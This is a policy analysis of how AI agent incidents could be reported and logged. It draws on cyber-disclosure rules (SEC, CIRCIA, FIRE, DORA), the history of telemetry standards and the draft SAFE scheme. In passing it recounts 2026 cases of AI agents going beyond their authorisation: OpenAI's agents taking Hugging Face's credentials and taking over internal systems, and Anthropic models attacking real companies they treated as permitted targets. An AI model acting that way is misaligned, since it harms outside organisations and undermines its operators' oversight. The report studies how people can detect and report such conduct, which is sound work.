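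A standard format does not ensure detailed disclosure. Since December 2024, companies have had to tag their Item 1.05 disclosures in XBRL, a machine-readable language for business reports. The tags help a computer find the paragraph about an incident's scope, but the company can still write one vague sentence there. The rule also lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response, and investors may not need those details. Thin filings are therefore weaker evidence against the usefulness of a report meant for incident investigators.

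The item numbers have proved to be poor labels. Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, used a language model to label nearly 293,000 filings from January 2022 to June 2026 by type of event. They found 309 filings about cyber incidents, only 48 of which used Item 1.05. After the rule took effect, about two thirds of the incidents still appeared under other items. These counts are approximate because, in a check using a stronger model, about 73% of the labels across all types of event were rated correct.

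Counting Item 1.05 filings would have missed most cyber incidents. An AI incident form could lead to a similar undercount if ticking a "loss of control" box triggered extra duties, because lawyers would decide when to tick it. A safer form would have one field for facts, such as whether the agent contacted a system outside its permitted scope, and another for the legal category.

The same study also supports an argument against common formats. Dolphin and colleagues sorted free text that companies had already filed into 119 event types, then discarded doubtful labels in a second step. When they kept the best-scoring 55% of labels, about 93% were correct. If language models can make ordinary prose comparable this easily, companies might not need to agree on a schema first. But a model can't recover facts that a company left out, and missing facts were the larger problem in these filings.

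### One incident, many forms

Companies often complain more about the number of forms than about any one form. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies, with seven more proposed. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form.

A single incident at a utility can still require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber of a recent panel held by Congress's audit office. Many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for closer alignment with other federal rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber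 leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA already excuses a company from reporting if it has given another agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, but only if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would file once, and the system would pass the report to the authorities responsible under NIS2, DORA, the EU's data protection law and two other laws. The proposal gives ENISA 18 months after the law takes effect to open the system, so companies could not start using it before mid-2027. Each law would largely keep its own criteria for which incidents companies must report. The entry point would not cover the AI Act, so a bank whose agent caused a reportable incident might still have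 to file a separate AI report.

DORA goes further than the entry point because it gives financial firms across the EU the same template for reporting incidents. The European supervisors who drafted the template cut the number of fields after firms objected to the burden. Its influence on British rules suggests that other regulators find the design useful. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has improved supervision, because the reports are confidential.

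### FIRE, a common report without a common log

The closest precedent for a shared machine-readable incident report comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 pieces of information that a financial firm might give a regulator about an operational incident, including a cyber incident. Of these, 39 are optional. FIRE has four sections:

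- who is reporting, and to whom
- what happened, how the firm discovered it and why it is reporting
- the severity, the services and customers affected, and the impact
- the cause, the lessons and any supporting documents.

The FSB deliberately left common triggers and deadlines out of FIRE. Regulators disagree about when a firm should report, but they can still agree on what "affected transactions" means. The FSB cannot require anyone to use FIRE and doesn't collect reports. Each regulator can adopt all, part or none of it, and a firm can use it privately to translate between regulators' forms.

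FIRE reports become more detailed as a firm learns more about an incident. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, an unofficial guide to the format, counts 19 essential items in the initial report, 33 in the intermediate report and 48 in the final one. The form has a section for changes since the previous report, so the regulator doesn't have to compare the two line by line.

The FSB supplies a data dictionary, an example in XBRL and validation rules so that computers can process the reports. The rules check whether a report's entries are consistent, but a report can pass these checks and still be false. Each report states one currency for all its amounts, which would remove one of the ambiguities in the invoice firm's logs. There is also a spreadsheet version, which BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) describes as a training tool that firms should not submit.

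Regulators and firms developed the format together over 18 months. They first surveyed which items people wanted, and estimated that more than 80% of these would take little or moderate effort to design. They worked out the difficult ones in repeated workshops and compared the draft with existing national forms. They then tested the format on several types of incident. The test could show whether people were able to describe an incident in the format, but not whether regulators would respond better to real incidents. The FSB (2025) reports broad support in its public consultation, but 16 responses is a small number for a worldwide standard.

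Britain is the clearest case of FIRE uptake so far. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and its banking regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, replaced their separate approaches with coordinated reporting rules that apply from 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). Firms will file through one FCA platform. Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* says the rules align with FIRE, while *Operational incident and third party reporting* describes alignment with DORA and FIRE only "where appropriate". No firm has had to file under these rules yet, so the FSB will have little experience to draw on when it reviews FIRE at a workshop in 2027.

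FIRE would partly fit an agent incident. Suppose that, after an update, a bank's agent starts sending customers' payments to old account numbers. The bank could use FIRE to report the number of affected transactions, the service disrupted, how staff noticed the problem and, later, its cause. The agent's activity records would help establish the transaction count and the cause. But the model's version and the agent's permissions would probably have to go in a description or an attachment, because FIRE is about the effects on a financial firm rather than how an agent works.

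A regulator that added its own fields for these facts would no longer be fully aligned with FIRE, because the FSB asks full adopters not to add items. The FSB has good reason to ask this, since local additions made the old forms diverge. The 2027 workshop would be a natural place to propose a few agent fields for all adopters. Financial regulators could then learn about agents through a report that banks already file, without first agreeing on how logs should record a tool call.

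### When the clock starts

Under the SEC rule, the four days run from the company's judgement that the incident is material. A company must not delay that judgement unreasonably, but it has some room to investigate first. The companies that filed seem to have done so quickly. Debevoise found a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and disclosing it, and nearly half of them filed within four. These figures leave out companies that did not file, such as one that took two months to decide its incident was immaterial.

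Materiality also measures harm to investors, which makes it the wrong test for some purposes. In 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had stolen call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the incident would materially affect its finances or operations. The SEC questioned why AT&T had used Item 1.05, which is for material incidents. That question makes sense for investors, but the customers' records had been stolen whether or not the incident was material to AT&T.

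An AI developer could use the same reasoning about an agent that breaks into a small company. The break-in might seriously harm the victim while barely affecting the developer's finances, although the SEC expects companies to consider reputation and possible lawsuits too. A rule for agents would therefore work better if the reporting deadline ran from an observable event, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission. DORA combines the two approaches by requiring firms to report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

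In the 2026 cases, such a trigger would have required OpenAI to report soon after it found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July, without any debate about materiality. It would not have led to a report in April, when Anthropic's first three incidents began, because nobody had noticed them. The triggering event also has to be fairly serious as well as observable, because if the trigger covered every unauthorised connection to the internet, regulators might receive thousands of reports about agents that had only opened a web page.

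Even with good records, someone inside the company has to pass the facts on. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar told investors that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information" after a cyberattack. The SEC alleged that Flagstar had learned the day before that attackers had taken sensitive customer data. The SEC also found that the bank's procedures did not make clear who was responsible for judging whether an incident was material. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. A better log would not have made that responsibility clear, just as it would not have made OpenAI's staff escalate their June alert.

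### Preserving first, explaining later

Half of the 26 companies in Debevoise's review amended their filings. Of the 20 that reported that data was accessed or stolen, six described the data in their first filing and nine did so in an amendment. One company blamed a nation state and later corrected this to a criminal group. The SEC rule allows for incomplete first filings. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) explains that a company must state which required information it lacks, then amend the filing within four business days of getting it.

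Outsiders can't check whether companies meet that second deadline, because amendments don't give the date on which the company learned the new facts, as National Law Review's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) points out. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide, recommends tracking the dates on which a company identified each incident, judged it material and filed. An AI incident form could require the equivalent dates for every update, which would take almost no extra work.

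Rules should also specify when a report must be updated. Under the British rules, a firm must update its report as soon as practicable after a significant change. TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms* lists examples, including when the incident's origin is identified, when its severity increases significantly and when it is resolved. For agents, the list should include a revised explanation of the cause, such as Anthropic's in September.

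These experiences suggest that the first report should ask for very little. Within a day or two, a company can usually name the system, say what it appears to have done and list who may be affected. It can also confirm that it is keeping the evidence. This may be the most valuable line in the report, because staff can analyse transcripts later only if they have been saved. CISA's proposed two-year retention period would leave time for the slow investigations that the agent incidents required.

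Preserving evidence is harder with agents than with ordinary breaches. After a cyberattack, the victim can copy its own disks. A company that deploys an agent can keep its harness logs, but it can't copy a model that runs on the developer's servers. It would have to ask the developer to keep that exact version available, and perhaps ask email and cloud providers to keep their logs too. Cyber regulators are familiar with this dependence on suppliers, since over 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to *Operational incident and third party reporting*. A duty to preserve evidence would work better for agents if the first company to notice an incident could trigger it for the others. Even then, companies would keep records of unnoticed incidents only for their ordinary retention periods.

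### Legal protection and candour

An SEC filing is public, and shareholders can use it in a lawsuit. In May 2025, banking groups petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing among other things that criminals had used the disclosure requirement to pressure their victims. That objection applies to public reports generally, and regulators could address much of it by keeping the first report on an agent incident confidential.

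CIRCIA offers more protection. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, use the report as evidence in court, or obtain it through a freedom of information request. Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely through the report. The protection covers the report but not the underlying logs, so a victim's lawyers could still seek those. Companies that report to CISA voluntarily can already get protection from public disclosure under a separate programme, as Mascellino notes.

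Companies probably disclose more in confidential reports than in public filings, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. SEC filings may be short because lawyers fear lawsuits, because investors need only a summary, or because the company doesn't know much after four days. A fair comparison would need confidential and public reports about the same incidents, and the confidential ones are hard to obtain.

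The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 instead protects companies when they send technical signs of an attack to each other or the government. It shields them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, since competitors might otherwise hesitate to exchange data.

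The law behind those protections expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it with short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that in early November, associations of infrastructure operators were urging Congress to renew it for ten years. It is unclear whether another short extension keeps the protections in force in December 2026. A company that plans to rely on this law to exchange agent data automatically would be taking a legal risk.

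Even when in force, the law protects only some of the information in agent records. The hostname and storage account that connected OpenAI's case with Hugging Face's are typical threat indicators, but an agent's chain of thought qualifies only if it describes an attack method or a vulnerability. The law would therefore not protect many of the most useful facts about why an agent misbehaved. Nor would it cover incidents that involve no security threat, such as the hiring agent that marked down applicants.

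CISA's new voluntary form has a similar limit. Its questions cover malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, to describe observed activity. This shared vocabulary lets CISA connect related incidents without receiving logs in a common format. The form would work quite well for the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be of little use for reporting an agent that pays a forged invoice with its own legitimate login.

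### When the reporting company ran the agent

Cyber disclosure rules mostly assume that the company filing the report is the victim. The SEC rule, as quoted in JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises the reporting company's own information systems or the information on them. If both companies in the summer's main case had been publicly listed, the rule would have applied first to Hugging Face. OpenAI might also have had something to disclose because its agents had taken over some of OpenAI's own systems, but not because of the harm to Hugging Face.

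A company may notice that its systems have been breached, but in Anthropic's case, neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had detected anything. If only victims had a duty to report, no regulator would have heard about those incidents. A rule for AI agents has to put the duty on the company that ran the agent, and should require it to tell the affected organisations as well as the regulator.

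The case for legal protection also changes when a company's own agent did the damage. Lawmakers shield breach victims partly because it seems unfair to punish them for being attacked. Shielding this company is harder to justify, since doing so might keep useful evidence from the people who were harmed. But the company has stronger reasons to stay silent than a victim, and it may be the only one that knows about the incident. CIRCIA's distinction between the report and the underlying records could work here. Regulators would get a candid early account that nobody could use in court, and the injured party could still demand the logs.

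The word "unauthorised" is hard to apply to agents because they often have a valid login and vague instructions. The invoice firm's agent had permission to make payments, and nobody broke into the firm's systems. An investigator would have to determine whether it had permission to pay that account, so a rule triggered by lack of authorisation would require the answer before the first report. The same difficulty arose when Anthropic's models treated real companies as permitted targets. A trigger based on what the agent did and whom it affected would avoid this.

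Finally, the company that ran the agent may have the agent's instructions, its reasoning and sometimes a copy of the agent that investigators can run again. A breach victim almost never gets such evidence, so cyber report forms have no fields for it. These records are also the most likely to embarrass the company, and under FIRE the company decides whether to attach them as supporting documents, unless the regulator asks for them.

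## Why did some telemetry standards spread while others stalled?

FIRE gives regulators a common report without changing companies' logs. Engineers have also tried to standardise the logs themselves, with mixed results. The widely adopted formats saved money for the companies that produced or collected the data, and came with software people could use straight away. Expert committees and government orders achieved less on their own.

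### Common Event Expression

One product may log a "user login", another a "user logon" and a third a "user authentication". MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, coordinated Common Event Expression (CEE) so that all three products would record these as the same type of event. CEE would also have had a dictionary of field names, so that every log labelled the time or the machine's name the same way.

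Two earlier log standards, IDMEF and XDAS, had not caught on. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this mainly to their use of XML, a wordy text format that some administrators didn't want taking up space on their networks. CEE therefore separated the meaning of the fields from the way software wrote and sent them, and offered several options for both. This made CEE easier to accept, but two products that supported it could still need a translator between them. MITRE expected translation to be trivial because the fields would mean the same thing in every format. But customers would still have had to install and maintain the translator, which reduced the benefit of switching.

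The CEE specifications never got past testing. MITRE's *News and Events* (2012) lists an alpha version in February 2012 and a beta in August. By May 2013, the government body funding CEE had changed its priorities and MITRE had stopped all work on it.

Cisco, HP, McAfee and Microsoft took part in Common Event Expression (CEE), MITRE's effort to standardize event logs. In February 2012 Red Hat, a Linux company, started a project called Lumberjack to build free software around CEE, with support from the makers of two common logging programs. MITRE later offered the specifications to anyone willing to continue the work in the same spirit, but the CEE website became an archive.

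The loss of its sponsor is the only documented cause of CEE's end. The many options may have slowed the project, but they don't explain why none of the companies took over its funding. Probably none of them sold a product that depended on CEE, so they lost little when it ended. Parts of the format survived, since NXLog's *Common Event Expression (CEE)* still explains how the company's older logging products can read it.

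### IODEF and STIX

Two other formats were designed for exchanging information between organisations. The Incident Object Description Exchange Format (IODEF), which the IETF published in 2007 and revised in 2016, lets incident response teams describe incidents to each other. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) describes threats, including attackers' methods and the addresses or file hashes that reveal them. Hugging Face could have used a STIX file to send other companies the hostname of OpenAI's package store. Neither format is meant to record everything a program does.

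STIX also relied on government money. MITRE developed it for the Department of Homeland Security, and the standards body OASIS took it over in 2015. In *DHS award to MITRE completed*, a message to the OASIS committee, the sender apologises for how long it took to get MITRE back under contract. The committee had met that week while the contract was still pending, so the project could continue at least briefly without its main sponsor's money, an arrangement CEE did not have.

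MITRE had also created CybOX, a general language for describing events on computers, with uses that included logging and incident response. MITRE dates CybOX from 2011 to 2017, when STIX, a more specialised standard, absorbed it. CybOX's descriptions may have survived within STIX because people who wanted to share signs of an attack had an obvious use for them.

Product support and official endorsements are poor evidence that IODEF or STIX works. A security product may support importing STIX files that its customers never receive, and a valid file can still name the wrong attacker. Judging the formats' success would require knowing how much data organisations exchange with them and how often that data is accurate and useful. IODEF and STIX are therefore weaker guides to what makes a standard succeed than CEE or OpenTelemetry are.

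### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry began as a merger of two open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. While both existed, the maker of a database or web framework had to pick one or support both. The merged project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a neutral home for open-source software, in 2019 (*OpenTelemetry Achieves CNCF Graduated Project Status*). It reached the foundation's "incubating" level in 2021 and graduated on 21 May 2026 (Virtualization Review, *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability*, 2026).

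Companies that bought monitoring tools had a clear reason to want OpenTelemetry. A company that used a vendor's own recording software had to change its code if it switched vendors. With OpenTelemetry, it can keep the code and change only the tool that analyses the data, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). The vendors lost a way to hold on to customers, but they could share the work of recording data from programs in every programming language and still charge for storage, dashboards and alerts.

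OpenTelemetry also supplies free recording software, so a developer can install a library and get mostly correct field names without reading the standard. CEE published its specifications before it had software, and was still waiting for that software when its funding ended. OpenTelemetry grew in stages. Its traces, metrics and logs are ready for general use, and it has since added profiling, which shows how much time and memory each part of a program uses.

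CNCF, which hosts OpenTelemetry, counts more than 12,000 contributors to the project from over 2,800 companies. That figure doesn't measure how many companies run OpenTelemetry or how much of their software it covers. But with so many companies involved, the project is unlikely to end because one sponsor changes priorities, as CEE did.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents remain unfinished despite the project's graduation. According to Groves, toolmakers began inventing their own field names in 2023, before OpenTelemetry offered any. The mid-2024 versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions covered little about tools or agents, and by early 2025 none of the large recording libraries had fully adopted them.

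Adoption improved after version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions gave messages a proper structure in mid-2025. OpenLLMetry, an early library that used its own field names, began switching to the standard ones in early 2026. Several agent frameworks, including those from AWS and Microsoft, now produce OpenTelemetry records without an add-on. Toolmakers were evidently willing to change once the standard could describe what their products did, but by then many companies had built systems around the older names.

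### OCSF

OCSF was based on an existing schema from Symantec, a security company that Broadcom now owns. AWS and Splunk led the launch in August 2022 with 15 other companies, including CrowdStrike, IBM Security and Palo Alto Networks, as Friedman reported in *Tech companies launch cyber framework to establish common taxonomy for information sharing* (2022). Version 1.0 followed in 2023. Companies that sell security products led the project for two years before it moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2024.

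Those companies had commercial reasons to support it. Agbabian, who works at Splunk, gives an example involving the company in *Paving the Way for Unified Cybersecurity*. Amazon Security Lake, AWS's service for collecting security logs, stores data in OCSF format, so Splunk's software can index it without converting it first, which makes searches cheaper. This makes AWS's service more useful to Splunk's customers and lets Splunk analyse data that it doesn't store.

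AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* says that adding new log sources once took weeks of custom work and can now take hours with OCSF and AWS's managed services, but it doesn't name a customer or give a measurement. The time saving is plausible, but the effect of OCSF is hard to separate from the effect of the services AWS is selling.

The participation figures are also hard to interpret. *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Joins the Linux Foundation* (Bly, 2024) lists over 900 contributors and 200 participating organisations. AWS more recently gave figures of over 1,280 contributors but still 200 organisations. The new contributors may have come mostly from organisations that were already involved, or the organisation count may be out of date. Neither count measures how many logs companies keep in OCSF.

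Official recognition of OCSF has been slower than its backers expected. AWS reported that member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had supported OCSF in December 2025, with ratification due by June 2026. The ITU missed that date. In August, ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed a tenth revision of the text, to match OCSF version 1.9.0 and fix its list of event classes. Russia submitted *Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas* (2026), which only registered ITU users can read. As of early December 2026, the ITU does not appear to have ratified the standard.

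The ITU project is older than OCSF. ITU's *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* dates from September 2019, lists Symantec among its supporters and gives the work low priority. While the ITU project remained under study, companies launched OCSF, released version 1.0 and built products on it. Ratification could still help in countries whose governments prefer official standards, but the schema spread among security vendors without it.

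### An order without enough money

After hackers used SolarWinds software to enter US government networks, the White House budget office (OMB) ordered federal agencies to improve their logs. Its August 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, specified what agencies had to record, in which formats and for how long. It defined four logging tiers, numbered 0 to 3, and gave agencies two years to reach tier 3.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 of them at the deadline. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity*, three had reached tier 3, none was at tier 2, three were at tier 1 and 17 were still at tier 0. These scores understate agencies' progress, because an agency stayed at tier 0 if even one of its systems failed to meet the tier 1 requirements. An official at one tier 0 agency said it had completed 98% of those requirements.

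Money and staff were the main difficulties. Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of funding or other resources. Two years was little time to secure a budget for people, licences and tools. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors. An official at another expected to need a team three times the size to handle the additional data.

Two of the three agencies that succeeded, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work they had begun before the order. The third, the National Science Foundation, credited close coordination with its log software provider and a better licence. The order may still have helped other agencies, since officials reported progress that the tiers didn't capture, but it could not provide the staff and software that agencies lacked.

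OMB cancelled its logging memorandum, M-21-31, on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) writes that M-21-31 had improved basic capabilities, but that some requirements, such as storing huge amounts of data without a clear use for it, were "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies.

The replacement focuses on what agencies must be able to learn from their logs, such as which account performed an operation or whose privileges changed. Logs must have accurate timestamps and stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each maturity level, so one weak system no longer hides progress in the others. After a breach, an agency agrees with CISA or the FBI on a format for handing over its logs. The government therefore still requires logging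 but has not imposed a single schema for sharing logs.

An analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned the harm that might come from cancelling the old rules before the new ones were fully in place. CISA published its detailed guidance 90 days later, on 20 August. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance warns that even a fully connected log can be useless if entries arrive late, lack details or have unreliable timestamps.

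*CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) says the guidance also asks agencies to log prompts, model outputs, and AI agents' decisions and actions. Barmettler works for Swish, which sells assessments of agencies' readiness and so benefits if the requirements seem demanding. If Barmettler's description is right, federal agencies will need much more than OpenTelemetry's default agent records, which leave out the text of prompts and outputs. Agencies must reach the lowest maturity level by 18 December 2026 and the "advanced" level by July 2027.

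### A log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email in Microsoft's cloud at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted. A log that Microsoft sold as part of a premium service helped reveal the attack, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

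The log, called MailItemsAccessed, records access to mailboxes. The State Department could use it because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence. Its staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log for suspicious activity. On 16 June, a day after the department first noticed anomalies in access to its mail, the rule raised several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the new alerts could have reflected normal activity, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

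Microsoft then identified 21 other affected organisations. The State Department's licence and the work of its staff had therefore helped them too, though some may not have paid for the log. When one customer's records can protect others, customers who decide separately are likely to buy less logging than would be best for everyone. Activity records for agents have the same problem, because an outsider may benefit more from them than the company that pays to keep them.

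Lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for enhanced logging, and the company announced in July 2023 that it would provide it for free, according to CIO Dive. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that CISA and Microsoft tested the free logs with a few agencies in 2024 and later extended them to all agencies. The Board recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge.

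The mailbox log did not show how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses and still had not found out by the time the Board finished its review in March 2024. Free access to the log would not have revealed the intrusion by itself, since someone still had to write the rule and investigate its alerts. But customers without the premium service could not have used this method at all.

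### Which explanations hold up?

The table compares six possible reasons for success across these cases. IODEF and STIX share a column because there is little evidence about their use.

| Possible reason | CEE | IODEF and STIX | OpenTelemetry | OCSF | M-21-31 | Microsoft's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers wanted it | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Agencies lacked money for it | Yes, especially after the attack |
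| Free tools | Just starting | Some | Yes | Some | Few | Only after July 2023 |
| Small, stable core | No, still in beta | Stable, but not small | Yes, then expanded | Stable, but not small | No, a long list | Yes, one existing log |
| Neutral owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only since 2024 | The government | No |
| Support from dominant vendors | They took part | Some | Yes | Yes | Varied | Yes, after criticism |
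| Legal duty | No | No general duty | No | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Ended in 2013 | Still published; use uncertain | Spread widely | Spread among security vendors | 3 of 23 agencies on time; later cancelled | Became available to all federal agencies |

Neutral ownership wasn't enough to make a standard spread, because CEE had it too and still stalled. OCSF attracted many companies before it had a neutral owner, although the move to the Linux Foundation may reassure AWS's competitors that AWS won't control the schema. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Cisco also took part in CEE, but joining discussions takes much less work than building a product around a format, as AWS did with OCSF.

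Stability seems to matter more than narrow scope in getting a standard adopted. OCSF covers many kinds of security event, but it reached version 1.0 within about a year, and AWS says new versions remain compatible with old ones. This lets a software company support it without expecting to redo the work a few months later.

The best explanation is probably that the standards that spread had a usable version and early savings for the people who had to adopt them. These cases can't show which matters more, because OpenTelemetry and OCSF had both. They also had the backing of rich companies, which could have spread even a mediocre format quite widely.

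Legal duties may work better when most companies already have suitable software. In 2021, agencies were given two years to buy tools, hire people and change their records. A duty to keep records that existing software already produces would be much cheaper to meet.

### Would an agent schema spread?

OpenTelemetry's agent conventions have most of what helped the rest of the project: free software, a neutral owner, support from AWS and Microsoft, and demand from engineers. But they don't have a stable version yet. Dash0, a monitoring company, argues that businesses with rules against beta software can start using a project once it reaches version 1.0 and graduates. Dash0 has a commercial interest in that adoption, but such businesses would have good reason to avoid the agent conventions in their present state.

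Commercial demand could spread a schema that still lacks fields incident investigators need, such as a record of approvals. Victims and regulators are among those who would benefit most from that field, but they don't choose the software. Federal agencies could change this by asking suppliers for records of approvals and permissions. CISA has to review its logging guidance at least once a year, so it could suggest standard fields in 2027, after agencies have tried logging their AI agents.

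There is a good case for finalizing a minimum core now. Companies are deploying agents while at least two versions of the conventions are in use, and every new installation makes a later change harder. AI coding tools may add to the problem because, as Groves warns, they copy the most common patterns, and most existing code uses the conventions from before version 1.37. A developer who asks an AI model to add telemetry may get outdated field names unless the request includes the current documentation. A long period of testing can also end without a standard, as it did with CEE.

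One argument for waiting is that a core fixed in mid-2024 would have had almost nothing about tools or agents. Frameworks still define workflows differently, and agents may soon work in ways that the current fields describe badly. Even a simple field can be wrong at first, as with the one for the model's provider, which OpenTelemetry later renamed. A mistake in a stable standard is hard to undo because software has to support the old field for years. The ITU's ten revisions suggest that it can be hard to keep a formal standard up to date with a schema that is still changing.

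Both arguments have force, but they apply to different fields. Messages, memory and delegation are still changing, so OpenTelemetry should leave those fields experimental for now. It could fix a core of facts that are likely to remain useful however people build agents:

- an identifier for the run and for each tool call
- the start and end of each call
- the tool's name
- the exact version of the model
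- the outcome, including a refusal by the harness.

Such a core couldn't explain the theft from the invoice firm, but the firm could use it to find the right run quickly and then look for the text, if the firm had kept it. OCSF could adopt the same core, and then less information would be lost when software translates between the two formats. AWS says the maintainers of the two projects have begun to work together.

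Old and new field names will have to coexist for a while. LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models, already records the provider under both the old and new field names. Groves recommends that companies use Weaver, a free OpenTelemetry tool, to check their records against the official list of fields.

If regulators later require the core, they should measure the share of tool calls with valid records, so that a company with 98% coverage scores higher than one with none. They could also require vendors to include these records in the basic price of an agent product. Vendors could reasonably charge extra for storing every email and document an agent reads, because that costs more. But a few short fields per call should be cheap to provide, and customers shouldn't need a premium licence to find out which tools their own agents used.

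## Who should hold the records, and who should see them?

Agreement on a few core fields would still leave open who keeps the records and who may read them. Under one proposal, the draft SAFE scheme that the Open Secure AI Alliance published on 4 August 2026, members would keep their own evidence, send confidential reports to a shared exchange and publish some of what they learned.

### What SAFE would require

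According to Axios, members would have to report an incident if an AI system does any of the following:

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects these to be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary. He also argues that the usual ways of disclosing software flaws don't fit agents, because there is often no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have had.

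SAFE is a security scheme, so it would miss some of the harm that agents do. The invoice firm's agent used its own login and revealed nothing confidential when it paid the thief, so the firm would probably have nothing to report. The hiring agent's discrimination would probably not be reportable either.

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a belief that the environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. Anthropic would therefore have had to report its incidents in July whatever it thought Claude believed, and its change of mind in September would have affected only the explanation.

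The draft sets several deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reports the one for customers, and Axios reports the others. The last column shows when each deadline would have fallen for OpenAI if counted from 20 July, the day OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials.

| Step | Deadline | Date for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | 20 July |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 23 July |
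| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days | 24 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 19 August |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

The early deadlines look achievable, since OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the case publicly the next day. The 30-day report would have been less certain to be ready on time, because Wijk and colleagues received their fullest set of transcripts only on their last visit, which ended on 16 August.

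Members would also have to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event, including records of human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026). TinyFish, which builds web agents, argues that such a list partly determines which incidents become visible. That seems right for comparisons between companies, because a company that keeps good records will find more of its own incidents and may look worse than one that keeps none.

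Published descriptions of the draft mention categories of evidence but no schema. Two members could preserve records of human approvals in formats that can't be compared, and a member using OpenTelemetry or OCSF would have to invent a field for those approvals. SAFE could address this by naming a schema. The Linux Foundation says the exchange might publish machine-readable policies and detection rules, which would be easier to apply if members' records used the same field names.

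### Who has joined

According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance began on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of the guidelines. The draft calls for independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, and would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers".

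OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined the alliance when Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company stayed out because it was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. He was objecting to the alliance's support for open models, not to incident reporting, so a separate SAFE membership might be easier for Anthropic to accept.

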